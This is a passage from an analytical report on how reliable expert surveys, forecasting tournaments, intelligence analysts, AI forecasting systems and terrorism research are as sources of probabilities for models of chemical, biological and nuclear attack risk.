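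All of this assumes that no chemical attack qualified, which depends on how the question is read. Lugar asked about a "major chemical weapons terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities", without defining "major" or "numerous". In 2006 and 2007, insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs carrying chlorine. The attacks killed people and made many more ill, but the explosions probably caused most of the deaths. The far deadlier sarin attack near Damascus in 2013 does not count, because Western governments and most outside investigators blame it on Syrian government forces and the question covered only terrorist attacks. A strict judge would not count the Iraqi bombs, but a lenient one might, which would raise the Brier score for the chemical question from 0.09 to 0.48 and the score for all four questions from 0.11 to 0.21. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided part of this problem in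 its survey about AI by setting a threshold of 100,000 deaths.

### The count of nuclear states

Lugar's question about governments is a sharper test of the experts' forecasts. He asked how many more countries would acquire a working nuclear weapon within five, ten and twenty years. The median answers were two, four and six. By early 2025, when the twenty years were up, only North Korea had done so, with its first test in 2006. Even North Korea may not count, because some analysts believed it already had a bomb when Lugar sent out his questions.

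Of the 77 people who gave a ten-year forecast, 69 expected at least two new nuclear states, as did 60 of the 63 who gave a twenty-year forecast. These answers are much stronger evidence of a shared error than the absence of attacks, because a predicted count can turn out to be far too high in a way that the probability of a single event cannot. Almost all the respondents overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, even though it was their own field.

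The 60 mistakes are not independent, however. One participant wrote that an Iranian bomb would speed up similar efforts in Egypt, Syria, Saudi Arabia and Algeria. If many respondents expected this chain reaction, their mistake about Iran led to their mistakes about the other countries. Modellers therefore have reason to ask separately whether Iran would build a weapon and which other countries would follow if it did.

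Two critics quoted by Booker and colleagues give different reasons for expecting overestimates. Carl Bialik, writing in the *Wall Street Journal*, argued that a greater threat makes an expert's knowledge more valuable and brings prominence and funding. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggested that people already inclined to worry about security threats are the most likely to become security experts. Anonymity or scoring might help if Bialik is right, but if Huemer is right, surveys would need to recruit people from outside the field. Lugar had already promised not to attribute individual answers, so nobody stood to gain personally from an alarming one. The field as a whole could still benefit from alarming results, and 79% of respondents said their country spent too little on non-proliferation.

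Lugar and Sam Nunn, who was among the respondents, had created the main American programme for securing and destroying former Soviet weapons. In eJournal USA, a US government publication, Lugar argued for extending the programme's work and loosening the conditions Congress had placed on it.

### Biologists and policymakers on biological weapons

Ten years after Lugar's survey, *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 59 experts about biological weapons in a two-round Delphi study. Gary Ackerman, who later reviewed Righetti's model, was a co-author. According to the Ars Technica article *Risk* (2015), the team invited people responsible for public policy on biological weapons. The US government had stopped funding certain influenza experiments until it could weigh their risks and benefits. Boddie and colleagues argued that such a review first needs an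 estimate of how likely biological weapons are to threaten national security, and of how likely legitimate research is to be misused.

The experts still disagreed widely after a second round, probably because they weighed the same thin evidence differently. A second round would probably have cleared up a simple misunderstanding or let one expert share a fact that the others lacked.

Biologists tended to give lower odds of an attack than other respondents, and older respondents tended to give higher ones. A panel's average can therefore depend on its members' professions and ages. In an invented example, suppose biologists average 20% and everyone else averages 60%. A panel that is one-quarter biologists would average 50%, and a panel that is three-quarters biologists would average 30%.

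It is not obvious which group to believe. Biologists know how often experiments fail, which helps in judging whether an attack would succeed but not whether anyone intends one. They also had a stake in the answer, since a high estimate could lead to restrictions on their research. Policy specialists may have seen more of the intelligence, but it has weaknesses too. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* criticises American assessments for focusing on narrow technical details and neglecting social and scientific factors, and describes intelligence analysts' contact with science advisers as limited and ad hoc. Older respondents may have remembered real weapons programmes, or may just have been more set in their views.

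Boddie's experts also judged states less likely than groups or individuals to use biological weapons. Similarly, 79% of respondents to Lugar's earlier survey expected any nuclear attack to come from terrorists rather than a government. No biological or nuclear attack has tested these judgments, but the sarin attack in Syria is a reason not to extend them to chemical weapons, where the worst case came from a state.

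Organisers still choose such panels by reputation. For *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*, researchers looked for people with a doctorate or long experience, several publications and the respect of peers, then asked participants to suggest others. Those criteria can identify people who know a subject, but they don't measure whether those people's past forecasts came true. Recruiting through referrals can also fill a panel with people who already agree.

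### Public forecasts of an attack

In 2007 the US Congress set up a commission on preventing terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. The WMD Commission's report, *World at Risk*, published in December 2008, predicted that terrorists would "more likely than not" use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless "the world community acts decisively and with great urgency" (as quoted in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*).

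The condition soon disappeared from accounts of the forecast. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* quotes the forecast without it, and remarks that the commission's text arguably did not support the prediction. Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues (2011), in *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion*, gave the commission's view as "very likely". According to their critics in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* (2010), the commission's leaders were by then saying that a biological attack that would change life in the world's democracies was highly likely within four years. They gave this a higher probability than the original forecast, even though it is a narrower event than the use of any such weapon.

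The commission almost certainly had a nuclear, biological or similarly grave attack in mind, and none took place. But its forecast lacked a usable definition of "weapon of mass destruction". American criminal law includes ordinary bombs, and prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber of April 2013 with using such a weapon. The prediction came true under that definition but failed under the intended one. Even so, "more likely than not" could mean as little as 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of no attack. The failure should therefore reduce the commission's credibility by only about half relative to a forecaster who gave a probability near zero.

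Forecasts of nuclear terrorism have covered an even wider range. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote in the 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism* that, on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. Matthew Bunn, also at Harvard, published a mathematical model in 2006 that gave a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack over ten years with illustrative inputs. John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, listed about twenty obstacles a terrorist group would have to overcome. Even with a 50% chance of overcoming each one, the group's chance of success would be less than one in a million.

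Bunn's figure is the risk for the whole world over a decade, while Mueller's is the chance that a single effort succeeds. Bunn multiplied the chance of success by the number of groups trying and how often they tried. With Mueller's figure, it would take hundreds of thousands of attempts to reach Bunn's 29%. Their main dispute is therefore about the chance of success, although Mueller also doubts that terrorists are much interested in nuclear weapons.

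Mueller's multiplication does not account for differences in ability between groups. A group that has overcome the first ten obstacles is probably unusually capable and likely to overcome the next ten. If one group in 1,000 has a 90% chance of overcoming each obstacle, that group has a 12% chance of passing all twenty. The average across all 1,000 groups is then at least about 1 in 8,000, more than a hundred times Mueller's figure. Bunn's estimate would still require a much higher chance per attempt or a great many attempts.

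No terrorist has used a nuclear weapon, which fits Mueller's view best. But even if Bunn's model was right, there was a 71% chance of no such attack in the first ten years after it, so those years favour Mueller over Bunn by only 1.4 to one. The decade without an attack favours Mueller over Allison by at least two to one. Neither ratio is large enough to change a firmly held view much.

The pessimists' four forecasts were also not independent, because they came from overlapping circles and partly from the same people. Allison answered Lugar's survey and later sat on the WMD Commission. Booker and colleagues list Bunn's model among the articles that cite the survey, and the survey's average for a nuclear attack was 29%, the same as Bunn's estimate. Someone who read all four forecasts in 2009 might have mistaken them for separate warnings.

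### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2002 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, publicly offered to bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in one event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted in 2017, for $400. Their reasons, set out in Rees (2021), *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, and an article by the science writer Matt Ridley, amount to a disagreement about two factors in a risk model. Rees stressed the number of people able to cause a biological disaster, which he expected to reach thousands or even millions by 2020, and he worried about individuals with the mindset of those who write computer viruses. Pinker put more weight on the share who would want to cause one, arguing that few people are eager for senseless destruction and that fewer still also have the knowledge and discipline to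 engineer a pathogen.

Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people. Rees had excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. The two men first put off a decision, then agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven named public health agencies had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The rule came from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which resolved as "No", so Pinker won.

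By then, both men leaned towards a laboratory origin, in which case Rees should have won. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted that way, and Pinker put the probability at 60%. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) accepted that winning did not settle the scientific question. Ridley had predicted the outcome because most of the eleven agencies had shown no inclination to say anything about the origin. In *COVID's origins*, Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues (2026) were still separating what is known from what is not.

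Even a clear result would have been of little use to someone modelling attacks, because the bet covered both accidents and deliberate release. If everyone had agreed that Covid leaked from a laboratory, Rees would have won without any attack having taken place, and the result would not have affected Pinker's argument that few people want mass death.

### Whether the warnings prevented the attacks

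People who gave such warnings can reply that governments listened and prevented the attacks by securing weapons and materials, watching suspects and spending more money. On this view, a decade without attacks is not evidence that the warnings were exaggerated.

The defence works better for the WMD Commission than for Lugar's respondents. The commission made its forecast conditional on a lack of decisive action, although it did not say how much action would count as decisive. Its appendices recorded that some programmes were on course, including one to help shut down Russia's plutonium-producing reactors, and that others had no clear end point. Lugar simply asked how likely an attack was. His respondents knew that governments were already working to prevent one, and a good forecast would have allowed for that work and its likely growth.

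There is also little sign that the survey itself changed anything. Booker and colleagues found it cited in only three federal documents and one Congressional Research Service report, and they found no policy based on it. Other warnings may have had more influence, and many warnings together could have mattered even if no single one did.

Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and a 2015 agreement limited Iran's nuclear programme for several years. If both countries would otherwise have built a weapon, there would have been three new nuclear states by 2025, half the median forecast of six. Prevention can therefore explain part of the error but probably not all of it, unless an Iranian bomb would have led other countries to build their own, as some respondents feared.

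Testing the warnings about terrorist attacks would require data on attempts. Better security for dangerous materials lowers the chance of success, but people who badly want to attack should still leave traces such as failed purchases, arrests and abandoned plots. If the warnings were right about intent and prevention stopped the attacks, those traces should be common, especially where defences are strongest. If few people wanted to attack, there will be few traces anywhere. However, good defences can also discourage people from trying, and governments keep some foiled plots secret.

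Forecasts would be easier to test if forecasters gave two probabilities in advance, one assuming a specific programme goes ahead and one assuming it does not. Forecasters could also predict earlier steps towards an attack, such as how many groups will seek a given material in the next three years. Those predictions could still be scored if the attack were stopped at the last step. The existential risk tournament described in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* included questions of this kind, on laboratory escapes and the development of biological weapons.

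## Scored forecasts by intelligence analysts, academics and generalists

Researchers have scored many thousands of forecasts about ceasefires, elections, border clashes and other political events that are far more common than chemical, biological or nuclear attacks.

### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known study began after the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over about two decades, he collected some 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Many questions offered three outcomes, such as whether a quantity would rise, fall or stay about the same, and the expert gave each a probability.

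Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reports that the experts did better than undergraduates but much worse than good statistical models. They were also overconfident, and the more experienced ones were no more accurate. Even the best experts' forecasts explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes. On that scale, 0% means the forecasts don't separate events that happen from events that don't at all, and 100% means they separate them perfectly.

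*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by the research consultancy Arb (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), notes that the "dilettantes" in Tetlock's book also had doctorates and were forecasting outside their own area. Tetlock's result is therefore not an argument for replacing terrorism researchers with amateurs, although many readers remember the book as proof that well-read amateurs forecast as well as experts. The result does suggest that if the leading specialist on one armed group is unavailable, a scholar of similar groups may do about as well.

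### Canadian intelligence analysts

Mandel and Barnes scored forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a probability out of ten in internal versions of their reports, and two outside specialists later judged which events had happened. In 94% of the 1,514 forecasts in the final sample, the probability was above 50% for an event that happened or below 50% for one that didn't.

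The average Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes split into three parts:

Brier score = variation in outcomes − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first part, 0.240, is the score someone would get by forecasting the events' overall frequency every time. The analysts' discrimination, or ability to separate events that happened from those that didn't, reduced this by 0.182. They therefore explained 76% of the variation, compared with 20% for Tetlock's best experts. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The small calibration error came mostly from underconfidence, meaning the analysts' probabilities were too close to 50%.

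A variation of 0.240 also means that about 40% or about 60% of the forecast events happened, whereas the attacks that a risk model covers may happen less than once a century. The unit's scale had no value between 0 and 10%, so its analysts never had to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000.

In one published example, an analyst thought it "very unlikely", or 1 out of 10, that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war in the next six months. Taken literally, that is a 19% chance over a year. Mandel and Barnes corrected for underconfidence with a formula that pushes probabilities away from 50%, and their best-fitting version turns 10% into 0.8%, or 1.6% over a year. When they rounded the corrected values to the unit's own scale, 10% became zero. A minister would conclude from any of these three figures that war is unlikely, but a risk model's results would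 differ greatly depending on which one it used.

Mandel and Barnes found 2,315 unconditional forecasts in the reports but could not score 372 that used words too vague to translate into a number, such as "could", or another 381 that had no clear outcome. Treating the vague forecasts as 50% guesses raised the average Brier score only to 0.097, so excluding them does not explain the good result. Mandel and Barnes also set aside nearly 600 conditional forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y is likely", which is the form many state-response nodes take.

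### Officials at military colleges

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite bias. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries at military colleges in Canada, Norway and the United States and at NATO's college. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Only 2,546 of the 63,130 answers, or 4%, were forecasts. The rest concerned facts that participants could have looked up but had been told not to.

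Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. The forecasts were even more overconfident, although those questions may have been harder.

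Friedman also tested whether wording affects the answers. For example, half of a group estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that Islamic State had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%, so the officials were too ready to believe whichever statement they saw. The organisers of an elicitation could run the same check by asking half the panel how likely a government is to retaliate and the other half how likely it is not to.

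Two minutes of reading about earlier officials' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274, which was still worse than answering 50% to every question. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution.

Friedman advises officials to treat an "unlikely" outcome as closer to 40% than to 10%. This advice suits the survey, where half of the paired statements were true by design, but applying it to a model of rare attacks would be a serious mistake. Someone who puts the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic at 1% may well be overconfident, but moving the estimate towards 40% would make it far less accurate.

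### Why the two groups differ

The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew and had some say in which predictions to make. The officials had to answer whatever questions were in the survey, on topics ranging from Saudi oil exports to Venezuelan refugees. Someone who knows little about a question is likely to be overconfident if they give a probability far from 50%. But it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time, as one of the Canadian study's authors wrote in the magazine Policy Options.

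Easy questions probably don't fully explain the Canadian analysts' results. People usually become more overconfident as questions get harder, but these analysts became more underconfident, especially on matters important to policymakers. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes later examined 3,622 forecasts and could code 2,013 of them. They again found good discrimination and underconfidence, and no evidence that easy topics were the main reason.

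Mandel and Barnes suspect that accountability made the analysts cautious. A manager reviewed each forecast, colleagues often commented on it, and the analyst might have to defend it to sceptical officials. Friedman's participants answered alone, in minutes, and nobody acted on their answers. The Canadian scores therefore measure an organisation's finished work, whereas Friedman measured individual intuition. Neither study varied difficulty, review and choice of question separately, so the share of the gap due to each is unknown.

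An expert on a risk-model panel could resemble either group. A terrorism researcher who has a week to write down the reasons for an estimate about one familiar movement works much like the Canadian analysts. If the same researcher has an afternoon to give estimates for thirty nodes, some of them about laboratory work, Friedman's results are a better guide to how much to trust those estimates.

### The Good Judgment tournaments

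From 2011, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a four-year competition between five forecasting teams. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes more than 200 questions that the intelligence services chose, on subjects such as oil prices, clashes at sea between China and Japan, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and won easily. Each year it called the most accurate 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters" and put them together in teams.

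*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers 743 participants over two years of the tournament and reports that the same people tended to stay accurate, so their accuracy was not just luck. The more accurate forecasters scored higher on tests of reasoning, knew more about politics and were more open-minded, and they benefited from training and from working in teams. The participants made more than 150,000 forecasts, but on only 199 events. Extra forecasts about the same event help to compare participants, but they add much less evidence about how the group would do on other kinds of events.

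The Project's forecasters were also less overconfident than Friedman's officials. Events they considered 95% likely happened about 85% of the time, whereas statements the officials were 95% sure of were true 62% of the time. The questions differed, and the forecasters had time to look things up, so the comparison does not prove the officials have worse judgment.

### Generalists against analysts with secrets

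A popular claim about the tournaments is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. It comes from a 2013 newspaper column, and people later cited a study by the IARPA manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues to support it. Goldstein's team compared Good Judgment forecasts on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014 with prices in a prediction market open only to intelligence staff. Participants in such a market buy and sell shares in possible outcomes, and the price serves as the group's probability.

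The Good Judgment Project's best method had a 34.7% lower error than the analysts' market. But the study had no group made up only of superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, acknowledge that the forecasts came from a mix of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, and that the company's website had added to confusion about this.

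The method of combining the forecasts probably explains part of the gap. The winning formula gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the result away from 50%. Nobody applied it to the analysts' forecasts. When Good Judgment's volunteers used their own prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. The analysts may also have been betting outside their specialities, since they chose their own questions.

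An attentive newspaper reader could have researched most of the tournament questions, so these results don't show that classified information is useless. Secret reporting may add little to a forecast of the oil price, but an intercepted message could be decisive in judging whether a particular group is planning an attack.

Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) compared the analysts' market with traditional intelligence reports. Five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probabilities they implied for a total of 99 events. These probabilities differed from the outcomes by an average of 42 percentage points, compared with 30 for the market's probabilities. The report writers and the market's participants all had access to secret information, so the study compares two ways of using it and does not test secret against public information.

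The readers' own judgment affected the result. David Mandel, who co-authored the Canadian study, reanalysed the data and found that readers who were better forecasters attributed more accurate forecasts to the reports. Their personal forecasts, made before they opened a report, were about as accurate as the market's. Stastny and Lehner replied that the readers' views explained only a small part of the forecasts they attributed to the reports. But on 22 of the 83 events with more than one reader, two readers of the same report differed by at least 50 points. A modeller who wants a number from an intelligence analyst should ask for it directly rather than infer it from a report.

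The probabilities that readers inferred from the reports also tended to be too high. Outcomes rated around 50% likely happened in 2 of 22 cases, and those rated around 70% in 8 of 24. The market's probabilities also tended to be too high, but by less.

### The existential risk tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put long-range questions to 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). They exchanged arguments for four months, with incentives to be accurate and to help others be accurate. In one set of questions, they estimated the chance that a given cause would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The last two columns of the table show the median answers converted into a constant yearly risk.

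| Cause | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Experts on the subject, by 2100 | Superforecasters, per year | Experts, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| Engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 0.04% |

The experts' risk estimates were about twice the superforecasters' for nuclear weapons and about four times theirs for engineered pathogens. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion. The choice between the two groups can therefore change a risk model's result severalfold, and a longer debate may not narrow the gap.

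The first accuracy results, from September 2025, do not settle which group to prefer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that had known outcomes, covering biological and nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual was no more accurate than simple rules predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

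Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation of individual scores. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. On these questions, combining several people's forecasts mattered far more than which group they came from.

The main exception was AI, where experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on four tests, while superforecasters had given 9.7%. Generalists who are good at predicting governments may therefore underestimate how soon AI systems will have the capabilities that a model of AI-enabled attacks assumes.

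The Institute also found that correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term catastrophic risk were all close to zero. The test was weak because it used only 38 outcomes, but it provides no support for favouring the superforecasters' low estimates or the experts' high ones based on who made them.

### AI forecasting systems

By July 2026, several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing test of forecasting accuracy. The Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one of them, from a developer called Cassi, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the test compares steadily improving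 systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems in a live contest by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals' lead was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still finished ahead of every AI system.

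Parity on these tests does not make rare attacks any easier to forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary questions, but argues that researchers still need to learn how its skill declines on other kinds, including conditional ones. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can also see the current market price, whereas no market price exists for how many biologists will try to start an epidemic. *The copier line*, an analysis of the published scores, calculates that 442 of 527 entrants did worse on the market questions than they would have done by copying the market price, and that none demonstrably beat it.

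AI systems are useful for estimating state-response nodes that resemble ordinary forecasting questions, such as whether two governments will exchange fire this year. A modeller can ask an AI system hundreds of these questions cheaply and score the answers within months.

### From common events to rare attacks

Some of the skill in these studies should carry over to estimating intent. Good forecasters start from base rates, notice when a question leads them towards "yes", and revise their estimates in small steps. Those habits guard against the overprediction that Friedman measured and that also appeared in Lugar's survey. They are most useful for questions about governments, because the tournaments asked directly about clashes, ceasefires and leaders.

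The attempt rate for an epidemic weapon is further from any question on which researchers have scored forecasts. Forecasters have to choose between very small numbers, get no feedback, and must predict the actions of people who may change their plans in response to defences. Respondents to Righetti's survey gave answers to such a question that differed by a factor of a thousand, and a good record of forecasting elections would not have shown which of them to believe.

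Scoring cannot easily fill the gap. The table shows how slowly years without an attack count in favour of the forecaster who gives an attack a 0.1% chance every year over the one who gives it a 1% chance.

| Years without an attack | Chance of this if the risk is 0.1% a year | Chance of this if the risk is 1% a year | Odds in favour of the 0.1% forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |
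| 50 | 95% | 61% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 331 | 72% | 4% | 20 to 1 |

Reaching odds of 20 to 1, a common standard for a convincing result, would take 331 years. A different scoring rule would not help, because the odds already use all the information in the outcomes.

The less accurate of two forecasters can still have the better Brier score after a century. One forecaster might put the annual risk of an attack at 0.1% and another at 1%. In each year without an attack, the 0.1% forecaster gains 0.000099 on the other. In a year with an attack, the 1% forecaster gains 0.0179, as much as the other gains in 181 quiet years. If the true risk is 1%, there is a 37% chance of a century without an attack, which would put the 0.1% forecaster ahead. If the true risk is 0.1%, there is a 10% chance of at least one attack in the century, which would put the 1% forecaster ahead.

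Ordinary forecasting questions reveal differences between forecasters much faster than the attack question does. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports a gap of 0.13 Brier points per question between the Metaculus professionals' forecasts and answering 50% to everything. If one of the two forecasters of the attack is exactly right, the expected gap between them is 0.000081 points a year, about 1,600 times smaller.

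A test becomes practical if forecasters judge many groups at once. If they estimate each year the chance that each of 100 extremist groups will try to obtain a chemical or biological agent, three years provide 300 outcomes. The chance that no group tries in those three years is 74% if the true rate is 0.1% per group per year, but 5% if the rate is 1%. Real groups copy one another and some attempts stay secret, so the evidence would be weaker than this calculation suggests. A modeller would still learn more about judgments of intent from three years of these forecasts than from a century of waiting for an epidemic.

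## What terrorism research and incident records can support

Anyone forecasting which extremist groups will seek a chemical agent has to start with how often such groups have sought one before. Terrorism researchers supply that base rate, and its accuracy is limited by what they could observe.

### The evidence behind the research

Terrorism researchers have complained for decades that their field lacks evidence. In *The Devil You Know* (2001), the psychologist Andrew Silke reviewed articles from the second half of the 1990s and concluded that problems identified in 1988 were as serious as ever. Researchers still could not explain why attacks happened or predict new ones.

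Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, found 14,006 articles on terrorism from 1971 to 2003, more than half of them from 2001 and 2002. They read the abstracts of the peer-reviewed ones. Only 3% appeared to analyse any data, 1% were case studies and the other 96% were "thought pieces". Their percentages imply that about 807 articles were on weapons of mass destruction, the most popular subject, and that about 16 of these analysed data. For the causes and psychology of terrorism, they imply about 388 articles, of which about 28 analysed data. The experts who answered Lugar's survey soon afterwards therefore had a large literature to draw on, but it contained very little evidence.

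Lum and her co-authors searched more than 20,000 studies for tests of counter-terrorism measures and found seven that were at least moderately rigorous. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, although attackers may have switched to other methods. Military retaliation, such as the American raid on Libya in 1986, was followed by more attacks in the short run. A modeller could use both results, one for an intent node and the other for a state-response node, but each depends on only a few studies.

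Terrorism research improved after that. *Research on Terrorism, 2007–2016* (Schuurman, 2018) classified 2,552 research articles and similar pieces from nine terrorism journals. Primary data here means first-hand material such as interviews, court files or a terrorist leader's speeches.

| | Silke's reviews, 1990s | Schuurman, 2007–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with some primary data | under 20% | 53.8% |
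| Articles relying only on a literature review | 62% | 39.2% |
| Articles using interviews | 10% | 15.8% |
| Articles without statistics | 71–85%, depending on the year | 78.1% |
| Articles by a single author | over 90% | 72.6% |
| One-time contributors | 83% of articles | 74.8% of authors |

Within Schuurman's decade, the share of articles with primary data rose from 48.1% to 59.5% and the share with statistics from 16.6% to 28.0%. Single-author articles fell from 77.1% to 68.7%. (In one passage, Schuurman gives the overall single-author share as 74.7% instead of 72.6%.)

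In the last row of the table, Silke's figure is a share of articles, while Schuurman's is a share of people. One-time authors make up a smaller share of articles than of people because each wrote only one. Schuurman's counts imply that they supplied at most about half of all contributions, so the improvement since the 1990s was probably larger than the difference between the two percentages.

However, the rise in primary data should be discounted, because Schuurman counted a ten-minute interview the same as years of fieldwork, even if the interview was with a police officer rather than a terrorist. He acknowledges that counting only first-hand information about terrorists would have produced a very different picture. Only two articles in ten years used clinical assessments. The 3% that Lum and her co-authors found is probably too low, though, since most authors do not describe their data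 in the abstract, as Schuurman noticed.

### The dispute over stagnation

After eight years working with American intelligence agencies, Sageman (2014) argued in *The Stagnation in Terrorism Research* that a decade of generous funding had brought nobody closer to knowing what leads a person to political violence. In his account, academics know how to test an explanation but lack the data, which the agencies hold but don't have the methods to analyse. A government funding officer once asked him why anyone should pay to gather information that was already public.

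Sageman had also worked on almost a dozen projects to model terrorists' behaviour, some using Bayesian networks. He found it hard to see any insight from them, and he blamed the lack of good data to test the models against. People who build AI risk models could easily have the same problem, since a network of linked probabilities looks just as finished when its numbers are guesses.

Lawfare called Sageman's essay provocative, even polemical, and noted that the journal ran it with replies from leading researchers. John Horgan and Jessica Stern also replied in the Chronicle of Higher Education. According to START's *Terrorism Research Has Not Stagnated*, they pointed to the Global Terrorism Database and to work by Gary LaFree, Sue-Ming Yang and Martha Crenshaw. *The Golden Age?* (Silke and Schmidt-Petersen, 2017) describes a field with far more people and money than before 2001 but continuing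 worries about quality. *Talking Stagnation* (Morrison, 2022) reports that the reviews prompted by the debate were more hopeful than Sageman was, though cautiously so.

For intent nodes, Sageman and Schuurman disagree less than they seem to. Schuurman concludes that the field has "begun to flourish", but he also thinks researchers are still a long way from confirming any answer to Sageman's question of why people become involved in terrorism.

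A modeller also has to check what a given terrorism scholar studies, because a long list of publications on terrorism doesn't guarantee any knowledge of attackers. In *Who Are the Terrorism Researchers?*, Phillips (2025) found 9,986 people who had written articles with "terrorism" or "terrorist" in the title, published from 1970 to 2019. Only 1,723 of them had written more than one. That smaller group included 281 psychologists, 257 political scientists and 172 people in medicine, where researchers mostly study what attacks do to victims. Nine of the 38 most prolific authors were in health-related fields.

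The group has become more professional and less geographically concentrated. In recent years, about 95% have held a PhD or a medical degree. Until 2010, on average about 79% worked in the United States, Britain or Israel, but by 2019 only 49% did. Phillips still finds few scholars in some countries with a long history of attacks, such as India.

Even good interviews with attackers do not give an attempt rate, because they leave out everyone who never attacked. Suppose 40% of attackers have a trait that 5% of the population shares. People with the trait are then eight times as likely as the average person to attack. If the average rate is 1 in a million per year, their rate is 8 in a million, but the average rate has to come from a source other than the interviews.

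### What counts as a case

Such a number usually comes from a list of incidents. For *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998, revised 2001), Carus searched public sources for every twentieth-century case in which somebody used, acquired or threatened to use a biological agent, and researched more than 270 allegations. His definition of a terrorist covers anyone with a political, religious, ecological or other ideological cause, including apocalyptic groups that want mass death and make no demands of a government.

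Carus confirmed 27 of 54 alleged terrorist cases, 56 of 82 criminal cases, and 97 of 113 cases that fitted neither category clearly. Nearly all the confirmed cases with an unidentified perpetrator were anthrax hoaxes, so "confirmed" may mean only that somebody made a threat.

He did find abundant evidence that some people wanted to kill many people with biological agents but lacked the ability. A modeller should take this seriously, because AI might supply the missing ability. The evidence doesn't show how common such people are.

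The University of Maryland's terrorism research centre, START, keeps the most detailed current records of incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced an earlier version of the database, with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes its successor, which has 593 events from 1990 to 2024. The events include plots and abandoned efforts as well as attacks. The database leaves out governments' own use of such weapons and, with some doubtful exceptions, crimes without an ideological motive. The coders use only public sources and interview nobody.

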